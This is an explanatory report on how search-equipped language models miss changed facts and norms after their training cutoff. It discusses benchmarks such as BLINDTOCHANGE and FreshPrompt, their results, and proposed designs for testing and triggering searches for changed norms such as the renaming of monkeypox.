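Recognizing when to search is still hard. The notice might also contain a term for the people at higher risk, a form of words for consent and the name of a vaccine, and some organization has probably issued a recommendation about each. Checking them all would take several searches for a notice of five sentences. If the model checked only the ones it thought doubtful, it would again be relying on its own uncertainty. A narrower rule, covering only the names of diseases or of groups of people, would require fewer searches but miss more changed norms.

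Worked examples might help a model apply such a rule, since they helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than the date did. But TA-ARE's examples are all short factual questions, and the clinic notice resembles neither an obscure question nor an easy one about the capital of France. A developer would need examples in which an ordinary writing task calls for a search, such as writing a leaflet that names a recently renamed condition. To see whether the examples taught the model to recognize norms or just to search more, researchers would also have to test it on writing tasks whose norms have not changed and count its searches there, as Zhang and colleagues did with their easy questions.

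## Do search-equipped assistants look for changes the question does not mention?

The Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy is closed until October 2027. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two prompts, both with search switched on. When they asked whether the museum would be open, the model searched, found the closure and suggested alternatives. But when they asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking.

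One benchmark measures how often this happens. Its questions cover whether a well-known person is still alive and whether an official is still in office, but not norms.

### Two questions about one event

Each test item pairs two questions about the same event. Let *K*<sub>old</sub> and *K*<sub>new</sub> stand for what was true before and after the event, and *A*(*q*; *K*) for the set of acceptable answers to a question *q*. A question is a probe for the event if the event changes that set:

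$$A(q;\, K_{\text{old}}) \neq A(q;\, K_{\text{new}})$$

A direct probe is a question about which of the two states holds, and every other probe is indirect. For example, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5, 2026. The direct probe is to ask whether he is alive. In the indirect probe, someone compiling an anthology on programming languages wants to invite a few veteran British computer scientists to write the foreword. Hoare was an obvious choice until March. For terms of office, one indirect probe is to ask which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on March 28.

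If a model correctly answers that Hoare has died when asked directly, but still suggests inviting him, it had access to that information. The difference between direct and indirect accuracy therefore shows how often a model misses a change because the question doesn't ask about it.

The term "indirect probing" comes from *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, in which Li and Goyal (2025) tested whether models apply new facts they have been trained on. They wrote their 60 questions by hand because GPT-4o could not write them reliably. Phukan and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.1 Pro write five indirect probes for each of 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms from Wikidata, all dated between February and June 2026.

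### Why three runs without search?

A model might leave Hoare off its list by chance, without knowing that he had died. To make this unlikely, the researchers first ran every indirect probe three times on each model with search off. They kept a probe for a model only if the model recommended the outdated candidate all three times. If a model names Hoare in half its answers, the probe has a one-in-eight chance of being kept. If it names him 80% of the time, the probe is kept about half the time, so a few chance omissions remain.

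The filter kept between 5% and 30% of the death probes, depending on the model. The results therefore show what happens when a model's memory strongly favors an outdated fact, as it does in silent norm drift. They do not show how often ordinary requests run into such facts. A trigger that looks for variation among sampled answers would probably detect little uncertainty about Hoare, since every sample named him.

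A language model graded the answers that were produced with search switched on. An answer to an indirect probe counted as right if it did not recommend the person, whether or not it mentioned the change. A model could therefore get credit just because its search turned up other candidates. This probably did not happen often, because most of the answers that passed mentioned the person, typically with a note about the change.

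### Results for eight models

The researchers tested six of the eight models with their vendors' own search tools. They also tested all eight with the same search tool and system prompt. Each model ran at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. For seven of the models, low effort meant no written reasoning. The table shows the median gap between direct and indirect accuracy, in percentage points.

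| | Deaths, low effort | Deaths, high effort | Ended terms, low effort | Ended terms, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own search | 40.5 | 27.5 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Shared setup | 42.5 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The median gap at high effort was 27.5 points, though the abstract describes that figure as the upper end. The largest gap was 51.5 points, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro with its vendor's search.

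Models rarely failed the direct probes at high effort. On deaths, they got at least 96.5% right in 13 of 14 combinations of model and setup. Their accuracy on the indirect probes varied much more. Each cell below gives that accuracy in percent, at low effort and then at high effort.

| Model | Deaths, own search | Deaths, shared setup | Ended terms, own search | Ended terms, shared setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
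| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 → 69.0 | 26.5 → 60.0 | 84.6 → 85.7 | 90.9 → 91.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 → 92.0 | 35.5 → 94.5 | 76.5 → 93.5 | 83.5 → 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 → 87.5 | 44.0 → 75.5 | 60.0 → 85.5 | 74.5 → 83.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0 → 72.5 | 31.0 → 77.5 | 34.0 → 83.0 | 48.5 → 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not tested | 77.5 → 84.0 | not tested | 91.5 → 93.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | not tested | 78.5 → 78.5 | not tested | 81.5 → 87.0 |
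| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 32.5 → 34.5 | no result → 78.0 | 68.7 → 72.2 | no result → 92.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.5 → 64.5 | 66.5 → 86.5 | 64.5 → 74.5 | 92.5 → 93.5 |

The filter gave each model its own set of probes, so small differences between rows mean little. Five of the models also answered 200 death probes that had passed the filter for all five, and the results were similar. GPT-5.4 was the worst of the five at low effort and the best at high effort.

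Only one combination did better on the indirect probes than on the direct ones. With its own search at low effort, Qwen3.7-Max got 30% of the indirect death probes right and 21% of the direct ones, so it usually failed even when asked outright.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on deaths in the shared setup at both levels of effort, although it is among the leaders on other tests of web search. In those tests, the question specifies what to find, even when the answer is hard to track down. Hoare's death is easy to find, but the request for a foreword doesn't instruct the model to look for it.

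### The date, the cutoff and an instruction to search

The shared system prompt combined several kinds of help. It gave the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff, and it told the model to search before answering if a fact might have changed since then. (Four vendors publish no cutoff, so the researchers filled in January 2026 for their models. Every event in the test came later.)

This prompt did not close the gap. Phukan and colleagues did not run the shared setup without it, so we cannot tell how much it helped. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 got 26.5% of the death probes right with the shared prompt and tool, against 58.5% with Anthropic's own search, so in that comparison the prompt clearly did not make up for the other differences between the setups. The researchers suggest that models may use an unfamiliar search tool less well without reasoning.

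The instruction also leaves the hardest step to the model, which is to identify that an invitation to write a foreword assumes Hoare is alive. The model has to do this before it can assess whether his situation may have changed.

### Where the failures come from

The shared setup recorded every search, so the researchers could sort the failures into four types. When more than one type fit a failure, they used the one listed first in the table.

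| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| **Reasoning error:** the model had evidence of the change and still recommended the person | GLM-5.1 found a report that the quarterback Craig Morton had died, then recommended him to lead a museum's selection process |
| **Ineffective explicit search:** the model checked the person's status but found nothing conclusive | DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for Ed Iskenderian, a hot rod pioneer, with the words "alive 2025" and found stories about his 103rd and 104th birthdays; he had died in February 2026 |
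| **Indirect search:** a search could have revealed the change without asking about it | Kimi-K2.6 searched for the archbishop at a Denver conference in January 2026 and found him there, a month before he left office |
| **No search or unrelated search:** nothing the model searched for could have revealed the change | Qwen3.7-Max ran four searches on British artists who draw on iPads, including one on David Hockney's landscapes, but never checked whether he was alive |

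When the change was a death, missing or unrelated searches made up at least 75% of failures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort. When the change was the end of a term, the four types of failure were more evenly mixed, and indirect, unrelated and missing searches together made up half the failures in the median combination. A language model sorted the failures, and one of the researchers checked a sample, agreeing with the model on 98% of the failures on deaths and 81% of those on ended terms. Failures on ended terms are harder to sort because it can be unclear whether, for example, a search for a committee's members could have revealed that a senator had left.

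In the Hockney example, Qwen3.7-Max searched a lot, but only for evidence that he suited the commission. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports on a study of a popular web search benchmark in which leading models mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of whether a system would notice a changed norm.

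When DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for Iskenderian, it put the previous year in its query even though the prompt gave the current date, and all the results were from before his death. A search for a norm could fail the same way if the query contains an old year or an old term.

### What more reasoning changed

Reasoning helped mainly by making models search for the change. On deaths, failures from missing or unrelated searches fell by an average of 28.9 percentage points between low and high reasoning effort, and accuracy rose by 28.1. No other type of failure changed by more than 5 points for any model.

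Claude Opus 4.7 shows this most clearly. The filter makes a model that does not search almost certain to fail, so its accuracy is roughly

$$P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{search})$$

At low effort, the model searched on 32% of the death probes and got 79% right when it ran at least two searches. Multiplying these gives 25%, close to the measured accuracy of 26.5%. At high effort, it searched on 77% and got 78% right when it ran at least two searches, which gives 60%, the same as the measured accuracy. Reasoning more than doubled how often the model searched but barely changed its accuracy when it did.

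GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 35.5% to 94.5% in the shared setup. At low effort, it ran no search on 58.5% of the 200 death probes that five models shared. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them, with a median of 16 queries per request.

The other models gained less. Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 78.5% because it already had few failures from missing or unrelated searches at low effort. With its vendor's search, MiMo-V2.5-Pro gained only 2 points on deaths. At high effort, indirect accuracy remained below direct accuracy for every model, on both deaths and ended terms.

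Two features of the test complicate these results. First, the researchers ran the filter only at low effort. With more reasoning, a model might leave out a very old candidate without searching, which would also reduce failures from missing searches. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because models searched much more often. The second feature is more important for choosing a trigger. Every obvious candidate in the benchmark has died or left office, so the benchmark does not measure how often a model searches when nothing has changed. A system that checked every assumption behind every answer could get a perfect score but would run too many searches to be practical.

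The results also do not cover the newest models. Anthropic's *Release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2, launched on November 9, 2026, with reasoning that is always on, so it has no equivalent of the setting at which Claude Opus 4.7 did worst. Nobody appears to have tested whether it makes the checks that the older model skipped. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so it may have learned about many of the benchmark's events in training, and testing it would require newer events.

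### Why do models check office-holders more often?

Phukan and colleagues think models check whether officials are still in office because officials change routinely, while a person's death is rare. If so, models use a rough estimate of what tends to change, which fits the finding by Fierro and colleagues that hidden states contain such information.

But death is not so rare among the people in these probes, many of whom are "veteran" artists, athletes or scientists. Hoare was 92, an age at which a man has roughly a one-in-five chance of dying within a year. A model that estimated each person's chance of survival would have had good reason to check. Models may instead associate change with the type of question, so that they search when asked "who is the mayor?" but not when asked "whom should we invite?"

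The wording may also contribute. The requests about officials ask for people who can act for a city or a state, which makes the office part of the question. The word "current", which the shared prompt tells models to interpret relative to today's date, appears in two of the six published examples about officials and in none of the six about deaths.

Developers have also paid particular attention to officials. Anthropic's chat prompts use officeholders as their example of outdated news, although these prompts do not apply to models called through the company's API, so they probably did not affect the test directly. In an update on election safeguards, Anthropic describes checking whether its models would search in response to more than 600 prompts about the US midterms. The examples it gives ask outright who is running. If training has a similar emphasis, a model could learn to check on politicians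 without learning to check on anyone else.

Under any of these explanations, a model would be unlikely to check norms that seem permanent. The name "monkeypox" had lasted for decades, a request for a vaccination notice does not raise whether the name has changed, and developers have less reason to test searches for disease names than for election candidates. A model might check such a name even less often than it checks whether someone is alive. The benchmark compares only two kinds of facts, so it cannot prove this.

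A model might be more likely to look for a change if its training text warned of one. Phukan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on reports of someone's failing health might be more likely to check whether that person is still alive. Reports of the summer 2022 dispute over the name "monkeypox" could similarly prompt a model to check whether the name has changed.

At least one example involves a norm. In a test for *LLMLagBench*, Llama 3.1 70B was asked indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. It answered using older, less protective US standards and expressed no uncertainty, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. This is a single answer, and nothing indicates that the model could search. The answer also doesn't show whether the model relied on an outdated standard or on one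 from the wrong place.

### A test for norms

A benchmark for norms could keep the paired probes and the three-run filter. It would need a different source of changes, some norms that have not changed, and scores that show where a system went wrong. Researchers could build it in five steps:

1. Collect changes that a named body has announced with a date, such as renamed diseases, revised clinical recommendations and new rules in style guides. For each, record whose norm it is, the old and new versions, and any transition period.
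2. Write a direct probe and at least one indirect probe for each change.
3. Run the indirect probes three times without search, and keep those where the model follows the old norm every time.
4. Add similar requests that depend on norms that have not changed. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, did something comparable for facts, with 783 questions that models could answer from older knowledge and 288 about events after their cutoffs.
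5. Score separately whether the system searched for the norm, whether it found the change and whether it used the change in its answer.

Suppose researchers apply this to the renaming of monkeypox. They use a model with a training cutoff of September 2022, give it a search tool and tell it the date is in October 2024. By then the one-year transition is over, so "mpox" is WHO's only preferred name. Since US agencies later returned to the old name, the system prompt also states that the clinic follows WHO terminology. The controls need the same statement because it is a hint.

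| Item | Request | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | "Does WHO still recommend the name monkeypox for the disease?" | No, it recommends "mpox" |
| Indirect probe with the old name | "Draft a clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination." | A notice that uses "mpox" and perhaps mentions the old name once |
| Indirect probe without a name | "Draft a vaccination notice for the viral disease, related to smallpox, that spreads by close contact and causes a painful rash." | The same |
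| Unchanged norm | "Draft a clinic notice about chickenpox vaccination." | A notice that uses "chickenpox" |
| Unchanged norm close to the change | "Write a caption for a microscope image of the virus that causes mpox." | A caption that uses "monkeypox virus" |

The two versions of the indirect probe distinguish a model that doesn't know the new name from one that copies the user's wording. The request for a foreword never mentions Hoare's name, but the request for a notice about monkeypox contains the outdated word, and a model that knows the new name might still copy it. The filter should therefore use the version without a name, so that the model has to supply one itself.

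The virus caption checks for overcorrection, since a system that replaced "monkeypox" everywhere would get it wrong. A test could also use an earlier change, WHO's August 2022 renaming of the virus's variants, in which the "Congo Basin" variant became "clade I". The model's cutoff came shortly afterward, so its training text could include the new names, but most of it would still use the old ones. Comparing results for the two changes would help show whether models also miss changes from just before their cutoffs.

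Separate scores distinguish a system that looked for the change from one that found it by chance. The table shows five possible results for the clinic notice.

| What happened | Searched for the name? | Found the change? | Used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system looked up the recommended name, found WHO's announcement and wrote "mpox" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It looked up who should get the vaccine, found a page explaining the new name and wrote "mpox" | No | Yes | Yes |
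| It found the same page but wrote "monkeypox" | No | Yes | No |
| It looked up the name but found only pages from before November 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| It wrote "monkeypox" without searching | No | No | No |

A test that graded only the finished notice would give the first two systems the same score, but the second would probably fail on a renamed disease whose treatment page still used the old name. The test also needs a strict definition of "found the change", because an official page containing the old name could easily mislead both a model and a grader. WHO, for example, kept "monkeypox" as a searchable term in its disease classification so that older records would still match.

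Looking up an unchanged name such as "chickenpox" may be reasonable, since the model cannot tell from memory which names have changed. But searches use resources, so the benchmark should report how often systems look up unchanged names as well as how often they look up changed ones. Suppose one system looks up 90% of the changed names and 85% of the unchanged ones, while another looks up 60% and 10%. The first would catch more changes but make far more unnecessary searches. Which is better depends on the resources each search uses and the harm an outdated notice would cause.

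A closer control would use the same request with and without the change. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested a writing assistant with search tools that they could control by date. With such a tool, researchers could give the model the notice request twice, once with access to pages up to October 2024 and once with access only to pages from before WHO's announcement. Because the prompt would be identical, the model should be equally likely to start a search in both cases, but it should write "mpox" only in the first. If it kept "monkeypox" in both, researchers could tell from the search records whether it had failed to look, failed to find the announcement or ignored it.

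A test of current models would need later changes, such as the renaming of PCOS to PMOS. The main obstacle is that there are few such changes. At a measured accuracy of about 50%, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 7 percentage points with 200 probes and 14 with 50. Wikidata supplied records of more than 2,000 deaths in five months, but guideline and style bodies make far fewer clear, dated changes. Researchers could write a notice, a leaflet and an email for each change, but these would not be three independent tests, because a model that misses a new name in the notice will probably miss it in the leaflet too.

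## Does searching on every question solve the problem?

An always-on system searches whatever the model believes, so confidence in an old norm cannot prevent the search. When a norm has changed, the chance of a current answer is roughly a product of three chances:

$$P(\text{current answer}) \approx P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{finds the new norm} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{follows it} \mid \text{found})$$

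Searching on every question raises the first factor to 1. The second factor still depends on the query and on what is online, and the third on how much the model relies on a page rather than its memory. Nearly all the measurements come from questions about facts. The exception is the set of reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected, which includes medical advice, legal doctrine and platform rules.

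### From the first retrieval-augmented models to FreshPrompt

Two of the earliest systems called "retrieval-augmented", both from 2020, fetched passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia for every input. Their developers trained the models to use these passages. By 2022 researchers were also putting Google results directly into the prompt, which requires no training.

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, simplified this approach into a method called FreshPrompt:

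1. The system sends the user's question to Google Search, word for word.
2. From each result, it takes a snippet of text with its title, source and date. It also collects Google's answer box and related questions.
3. It sorts these from oldest to newest and keeps the most recent, so that the newest text stands closest to the question.
4. It adds five worked examples of reasoning over dated results, and the model answers.

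They tested it in April 2023 on 500 factual questions. An answer counted as right only if every claim in it was correct and up to date. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Type of question | From memory | With FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes within a year or so | 12.0 | 59.2 |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0 | 77.6 |
| Answer almost never changes | 64.3 | 94.4 |
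| Question contains a false premise | 33.9 | 71.0 |
| All | 28.6 | 75.6 |

Norms mostly resemble the slow-changing questions, where searching helped most. Strict scoring partly explains the 4.0%. GPT-4 often warned that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and the graders accepted such an answer only if the fact had clearly not changed. When they judged only the main answer, GPT-4 got 46.4% of all questions right from memory and 77.8% with FreshPrompt.

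Most current assistants do not search on every question. As Kale describes, the search tools built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's models let the model decide whether to search and what to search for. Today's closest product to always-on retrieval is "deep research", in which a system gathers many sources before it writes a report.

### What should the system search for?

Searching with the user's exact words works well when the user asks about the thing that may have changed, as in "How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?" It works poorly for a request to write a clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination, because the user is asking for a piece of writing and assumes the disease's name is current.

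The table shows four queries that a system might run for the notice in October 2024, using a model whose training text ends in September 2022. The results are guesses for illustration.

| Query | Where it comes from | Pages it might return |
|---|---|---|
| "Draft a clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination" | The request, word for word | Sample notices, many of them from the 2022 outbreak and under the old name |
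| "monkeypox vaccine eligibility" | The model, checking the medical content | Official guidance, with "mpox" on newer pages and "monkeypox" on older ones |
| "monkeypox clinic poster 2022" | The model, adding the last year it knows | Pages written before the renaming |
| "recommended name for monkeypox" | The model, checking the term | WHO's announcement |

Only the last query is about the norm, and the model has little reason to write it unless it already suspects that the name has changed. A model that searches on every question no longer has to decide whether to search, but it still has to decide what to search for, and it won't look up a name it never doubts.

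A good search engine makes this less serious, because it may treat "monkeypox" and "mpox" as the same subject and return pages with either name. It helps less when a name has just changed. In the summer of 2026, a search for advice on PCOS covered decades of pages under the old name and only a few weeks of pages under "PMOS". Current pages can mislead too. The CDC has gone back to "monkeypox", so a clinic that follows WHO could get a notice that uses the wrong name, taken from an up-to-date official source.

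Models tend to write queries from what they already believe. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind The Decoder's report on search agents, found that agents drew more than half of their queries from their own hypotheses. This was often sensible on the benchmark studied, because the agents could answer up to 44.5% of the questions without any tools. But when a norm has changed, the hypothesis is the old norm, and a search designed to confirm it may succeed.

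### Optional search against compulsory search

Kale's *Look It Up* compares models that choose when to search with a pipeline that always searches. The paper first appeared in 2025, but its current version reports experiments from August 2026. Its 288 questions ask directly about facts, such as who holds a post, and include temporal cues such as "currently" or "as of now". Every answer changed after the models' cutoffs, but none of the questions are about norms.

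Each model could run up to two searches with its vendor's own tool. The fixed pipeline instead searched Google for every question, took the top two results and had the same model summarize their titles and snippets. The model then answered from that summary with its own search tool switched off. All figures are percentages of the 288 questions.

| Model | Searched when free to choose | Right with its own search | Right with the fixed pipeline |
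|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

Skipped searches explain only part of the gap between the models and the fixed pipeline. No model answered any question correctly without searching, so GPT-5's 71.4% came entirely from the 92.1% of questions on which it searched. It got about 77.5% of those right. If it had done equally well on the rest, searching on every question would have added about 6 points, but the fixed pipeline was 19.5 points ahead. The same calculation gives gains of 4 to 10 points across the four models, compared with gaps of 19 to 25.

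The rest of the difference must come from something other than the decision to search. The pipeline used a different search engine and differed in how it chose results and passed them to the model, so Kale presents this as a comparison of two whole systems. A cleaner test would keep the vendor's tool and change only whether the model has to use it.

Two annotators examined a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search and looked for the earliest step that had gone wrong:

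- **The query** was at fault in 39% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. In an example from a companion set of older questions, the model was asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named a later chief executive.
- **The sources** were outdated, unreliable or insufficient in 40% to 53% of cases.
- **The use of the evidence** was at fault in 7% to 16% of cases. Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model found a list of host cities that included Paris and answered "Tokyo".

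(The three shares for GPT-5 add up to more than 100%, so at least one is wrong.) The Tokyo answer shows that a system can give an outdated answer even after a successful search. Such cases were the least common, and most failures came from what the system searched for or what it found. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of a study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, describes a similar pattern for questions about daily news, where wrong answers usually followed a search that returned unhelpful articles.

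Searching again did not reliably fix a failed search. GPT-5 mini was right on 84% of the questions where it searched once and 68% of those where it searched twice. A model is more likely to search again on a hard question, so the lower figure does not show that the second search did harm.

Searching cost about one cent a question, since both vendors charge $10 per 1,000 searches, excluding the cost of having the model read the results. One cent is trivial for a patient leaflet that a clinic will print hundreds of times. For an assistant that handles ten million messages a day, searching on every one would cost about $100,000 a day, mostly for messages where nothing has changed.

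### When a search makes the answer worse

Kale also tested 783 older questions about stable facts, which the models could in principle answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, searched on 681 of them. Compared with its answers from memory, searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong. The paper's tables are inconsistent for the other three models.

The search tool also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 without the tool to 0.27 with it, and the gap rose for the other three models too. A system that searched every time and then used the model's confidence to decide whether to look further would therefore rely on a worse signal.

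Another danger is that a model with a search tool will answer questions that have no proper answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned the unknown future, some contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some left out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). On these, a model got credit for saying that it didn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

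They measured cost as a weighted count of tokens and searches for each correct response:

$$\text{cost per correct response} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

Here *g* is the number of tokens the model wrote, *x* the number it read and *s* the number of searches.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right on answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
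| Held back on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

The average drop in the second row is larger than the drop for most models because one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average drop shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.5. The models were free not to search, and the reported costs imply that they averaged fewer than one search per question. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering a search tool, and requiring a search on every question could do more harm or less.

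The questions with missing context are the most relevant to norms, which often depend on a place or community that the user has not named. Models held back from answering only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. If the pattern for facts also holds for norms, always searching would make a model slightly more likely to present one group's norm as the user's.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia that the models searched with one from 2018. Average accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, presumably because few of the answers had changed in seven years. A system that searches on every question can therefore do well on a standard test even when the text it searches is too old to include any recent change in norms.

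### Outdated pages

A search can also return a norm that has since been replaced. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models outdated documents, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen abandoned 37%. Those shares rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

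The developer of a system that always searches still has to decide when the model should trust the results over its memory. An instruction to believe whatever the search returns helps a model that remembers "monkeypox" when the page uses the newer name, "mpox". But the same instruction misleads a model that has learned the newer of two medical guidelines if the search returns a page with the older one.

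Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 requests depend on norms that have changed since the model's cutoff, and 200 on norms that changed earlier and that the model has learned in their new form. If a search finds the new norm for 70% of the 20 and the model follows it, always searching corrects 14 answers. If a search returns only an outdated page for 10% of the 200, and the model follows that page 30% of the time, 6 right answers become wrong. The net gain is 8 right answers, but if the model followed outdated pages at the higher rate of 66%, about 13 right answers would become wrong, nearly cancelling the 14 corrections.

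Dates on the pages are of limited help. For each of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. One date fell while the advice still applied and the other after it had been replaced. Given only the dates, the models changed their answers little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 to 50, depending on the format.

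The models could apply a stated expiry date but did not infer one from the document's age. Few web pages include such a date. WHO's announcement comes close because it set a one-year transition, but nothing on a clinic's poster from August 2022 shows that its wording is out of date.

Systems can also sort the results before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that ranked documents by relevance, recency and signs that something had replaced them. With one current document and two outdated ones, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top. FreshPrompt's ordering by date had a smaller effect. In a version that used only text snippets, GPT-4 got 74.8% right with the newest results last and 72.4% with the results in random order.

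*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects factual questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models such as GPT-4.1 scored close to zero on the hardest of them. Questions of etiquette may be harder still, because search results can disagree without any of them being outdated.

### Checking every assumption in a draft

A stronger version of always-on retrieval would search after the model has written a draft. The system would list everything the draft assumes, look up each item and revise. Phukan and colleagues suggest adding an instruction such as "Before finalizing your answer, verify the facts it relies on."

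Checking the terms in a draft turns an indirect probe into a direct one. After the model writes "Monkeypox vaccination" at the top of a notice, the term can be checked with the question "Is monkeypox still the recommended name?" When models reason at length, they rarely fail questions of this kind about deaths and terms of office. The method also doesn't require the model to doubt the term or the user to give a temporal cue.

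Phukan and colleagues did not test the instruction, but they speculate that it would help, because models that reasoned more also searched more for changes and gave better answers. They also explain why it would not be enough. A model that recommends a speaker does not write in its draft that the speaker is alive, so it first has to identify what it has assumed. It must then check each assumption for each person it recommends, replace anyone who fails, and check the replacements too.

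The size of that burden depends on which part of it one looks at. If a draft makes *k* recommendations with *m* assumptions each, and a share *f* of candidates turn out to be unsuitable, the expected number of checks is

$$\frac{k \times m}{1 - f}$$

Five recommendations with four assumptions each require about 22 checks if one candidate in ten is unsuitable, and only two of those checks are due to replacements. If half the candidates fail, replacements raise the total to 40. For ordinary requests, the number of checks therefore depends mostly on the number of assumptions. At one cent a search, 22 checks cost 22 cents and make the user wait.

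In the clinic notice, too, after changing "monkeypox" to "mpox", the system has to check whether "monkeypox virus" should also change. By WHO's usage, it should not. The model would also have to include the name on its list. If it treats the name as simply what the disease is called, it may list only the vaccine and the eligibility rules.

Two experiments tested narrower instructions of this kind on questions about facts. Vu and colleagues added a line to FreshPrompt asking the model to check whether the question contained a valid premise. GPT-4's accuracy on questions with false premises rose from 71.0% to 77.4%, and its overall accuracy barely changed. GPT-3.5 also got better at spotting false premises, but its accuracy on questions with valid premises fell from 62.5% to 27.1%. Xie and colleagues had models judge whether a question was answerable before answering it. The models declined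 to answer 61.5% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, and scored 1.5 points lower on the answerable ones.

These results suggest that capable models can examine assumptions without rejecting too many good ones. But both instructions direct the model to the question, where the assumption is easy to see. To check a draft for outdated norms, the model has to find its own unstated assumptions.

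Even a perfect check of the draft would miss some changes. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to go on safari next month. A drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve, but the system confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it, although the user would see far more animals elsewhere. It is easy to infer from a drought that a safari will be poor, but hard to think of everything that could spoil a safari. Phukan and colleagues conclude that such cases require continuing to train the model on recent text, so that it has already learned about the drought.

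Norms can change in the same way, by requiring something new instead of ruling out something old. A leaflet that says only "PCOS" should now give "PMOS" as well, but a system could check every sentence and find each one medically correct. To notice the omission, it would have to look up what such a leaflet should now contain, and no sentence in the draft would prompt that search.

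## Can a search be triggered by how likely a norm is to have changed?

A model that searches on every question searches as often for a norm that changes once a century as for one that changes every year. A search could instead be triggered when the estimated chance that a norm has changed since the cutoff is high enough, even if the model is confident in its answer. Someone would have to supply that estimate, though, and nearly all attempts so far have been for facts rather than norms.

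### A rule based on the rate of change

Suppose that norms of some kind change at a constant average rate of *r* times a year, and that *t* years have passed since the cutoff. Divide that time into *n* short periods. The chance of a change in any one period is about *rt/n*, so the chance that the norm gets through all of them is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ, which approaches *e*⁻ʳᵗ as the periods get shorter. That is the survival probability. The chance of a change is what remains:

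$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

A search is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

$$(1 - e^{-rt}) \times c \times L > k$$

Here *c* is the chance that a search corrects a stale answer, *L* is the loss from leaving it stale, and *k* is the cost of the search. The table applies the rule 18 months after the cutoff (*t* = 1.5), with *k* at one cent and *c* at 60%. The change rates are invented.

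| What the answer depends on | Chance of a change | A search pays if a stale answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| An office that people hold for five years on average | 26% | 6 cents |
| A convention that lasts thirty years on average | 5% | 34 cents |
| Ten such conventions, changing independently | 39% for at least one | 34 cents per convention, with a separate search for each |

The last row shows why a long answer is riskier than it looks. If a letter has a 5% chance of breaking each of ten conventions, it has a better than one-in-three chance of breaking at least one. Checking all ten takes ten searches, so the break-even point for each convention does not change.

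The loss from an outdated norm can easily exceed 34 cents in a leaflet that a clinic will hand to hundreds of patients, but the loss from a slightly dated greeting in a birthday message may not reach that amount. An uncertainty trigger with a fixed threshold would treat the two alike because it ignores the loss.

The rule assumes that searching never does harm. If a search turns a right answer wrong with probability *h*, the condition becomes

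$$\big[(1 - e^{-rt})\,c - e^{-rt}\,h\big] \times L > k$$

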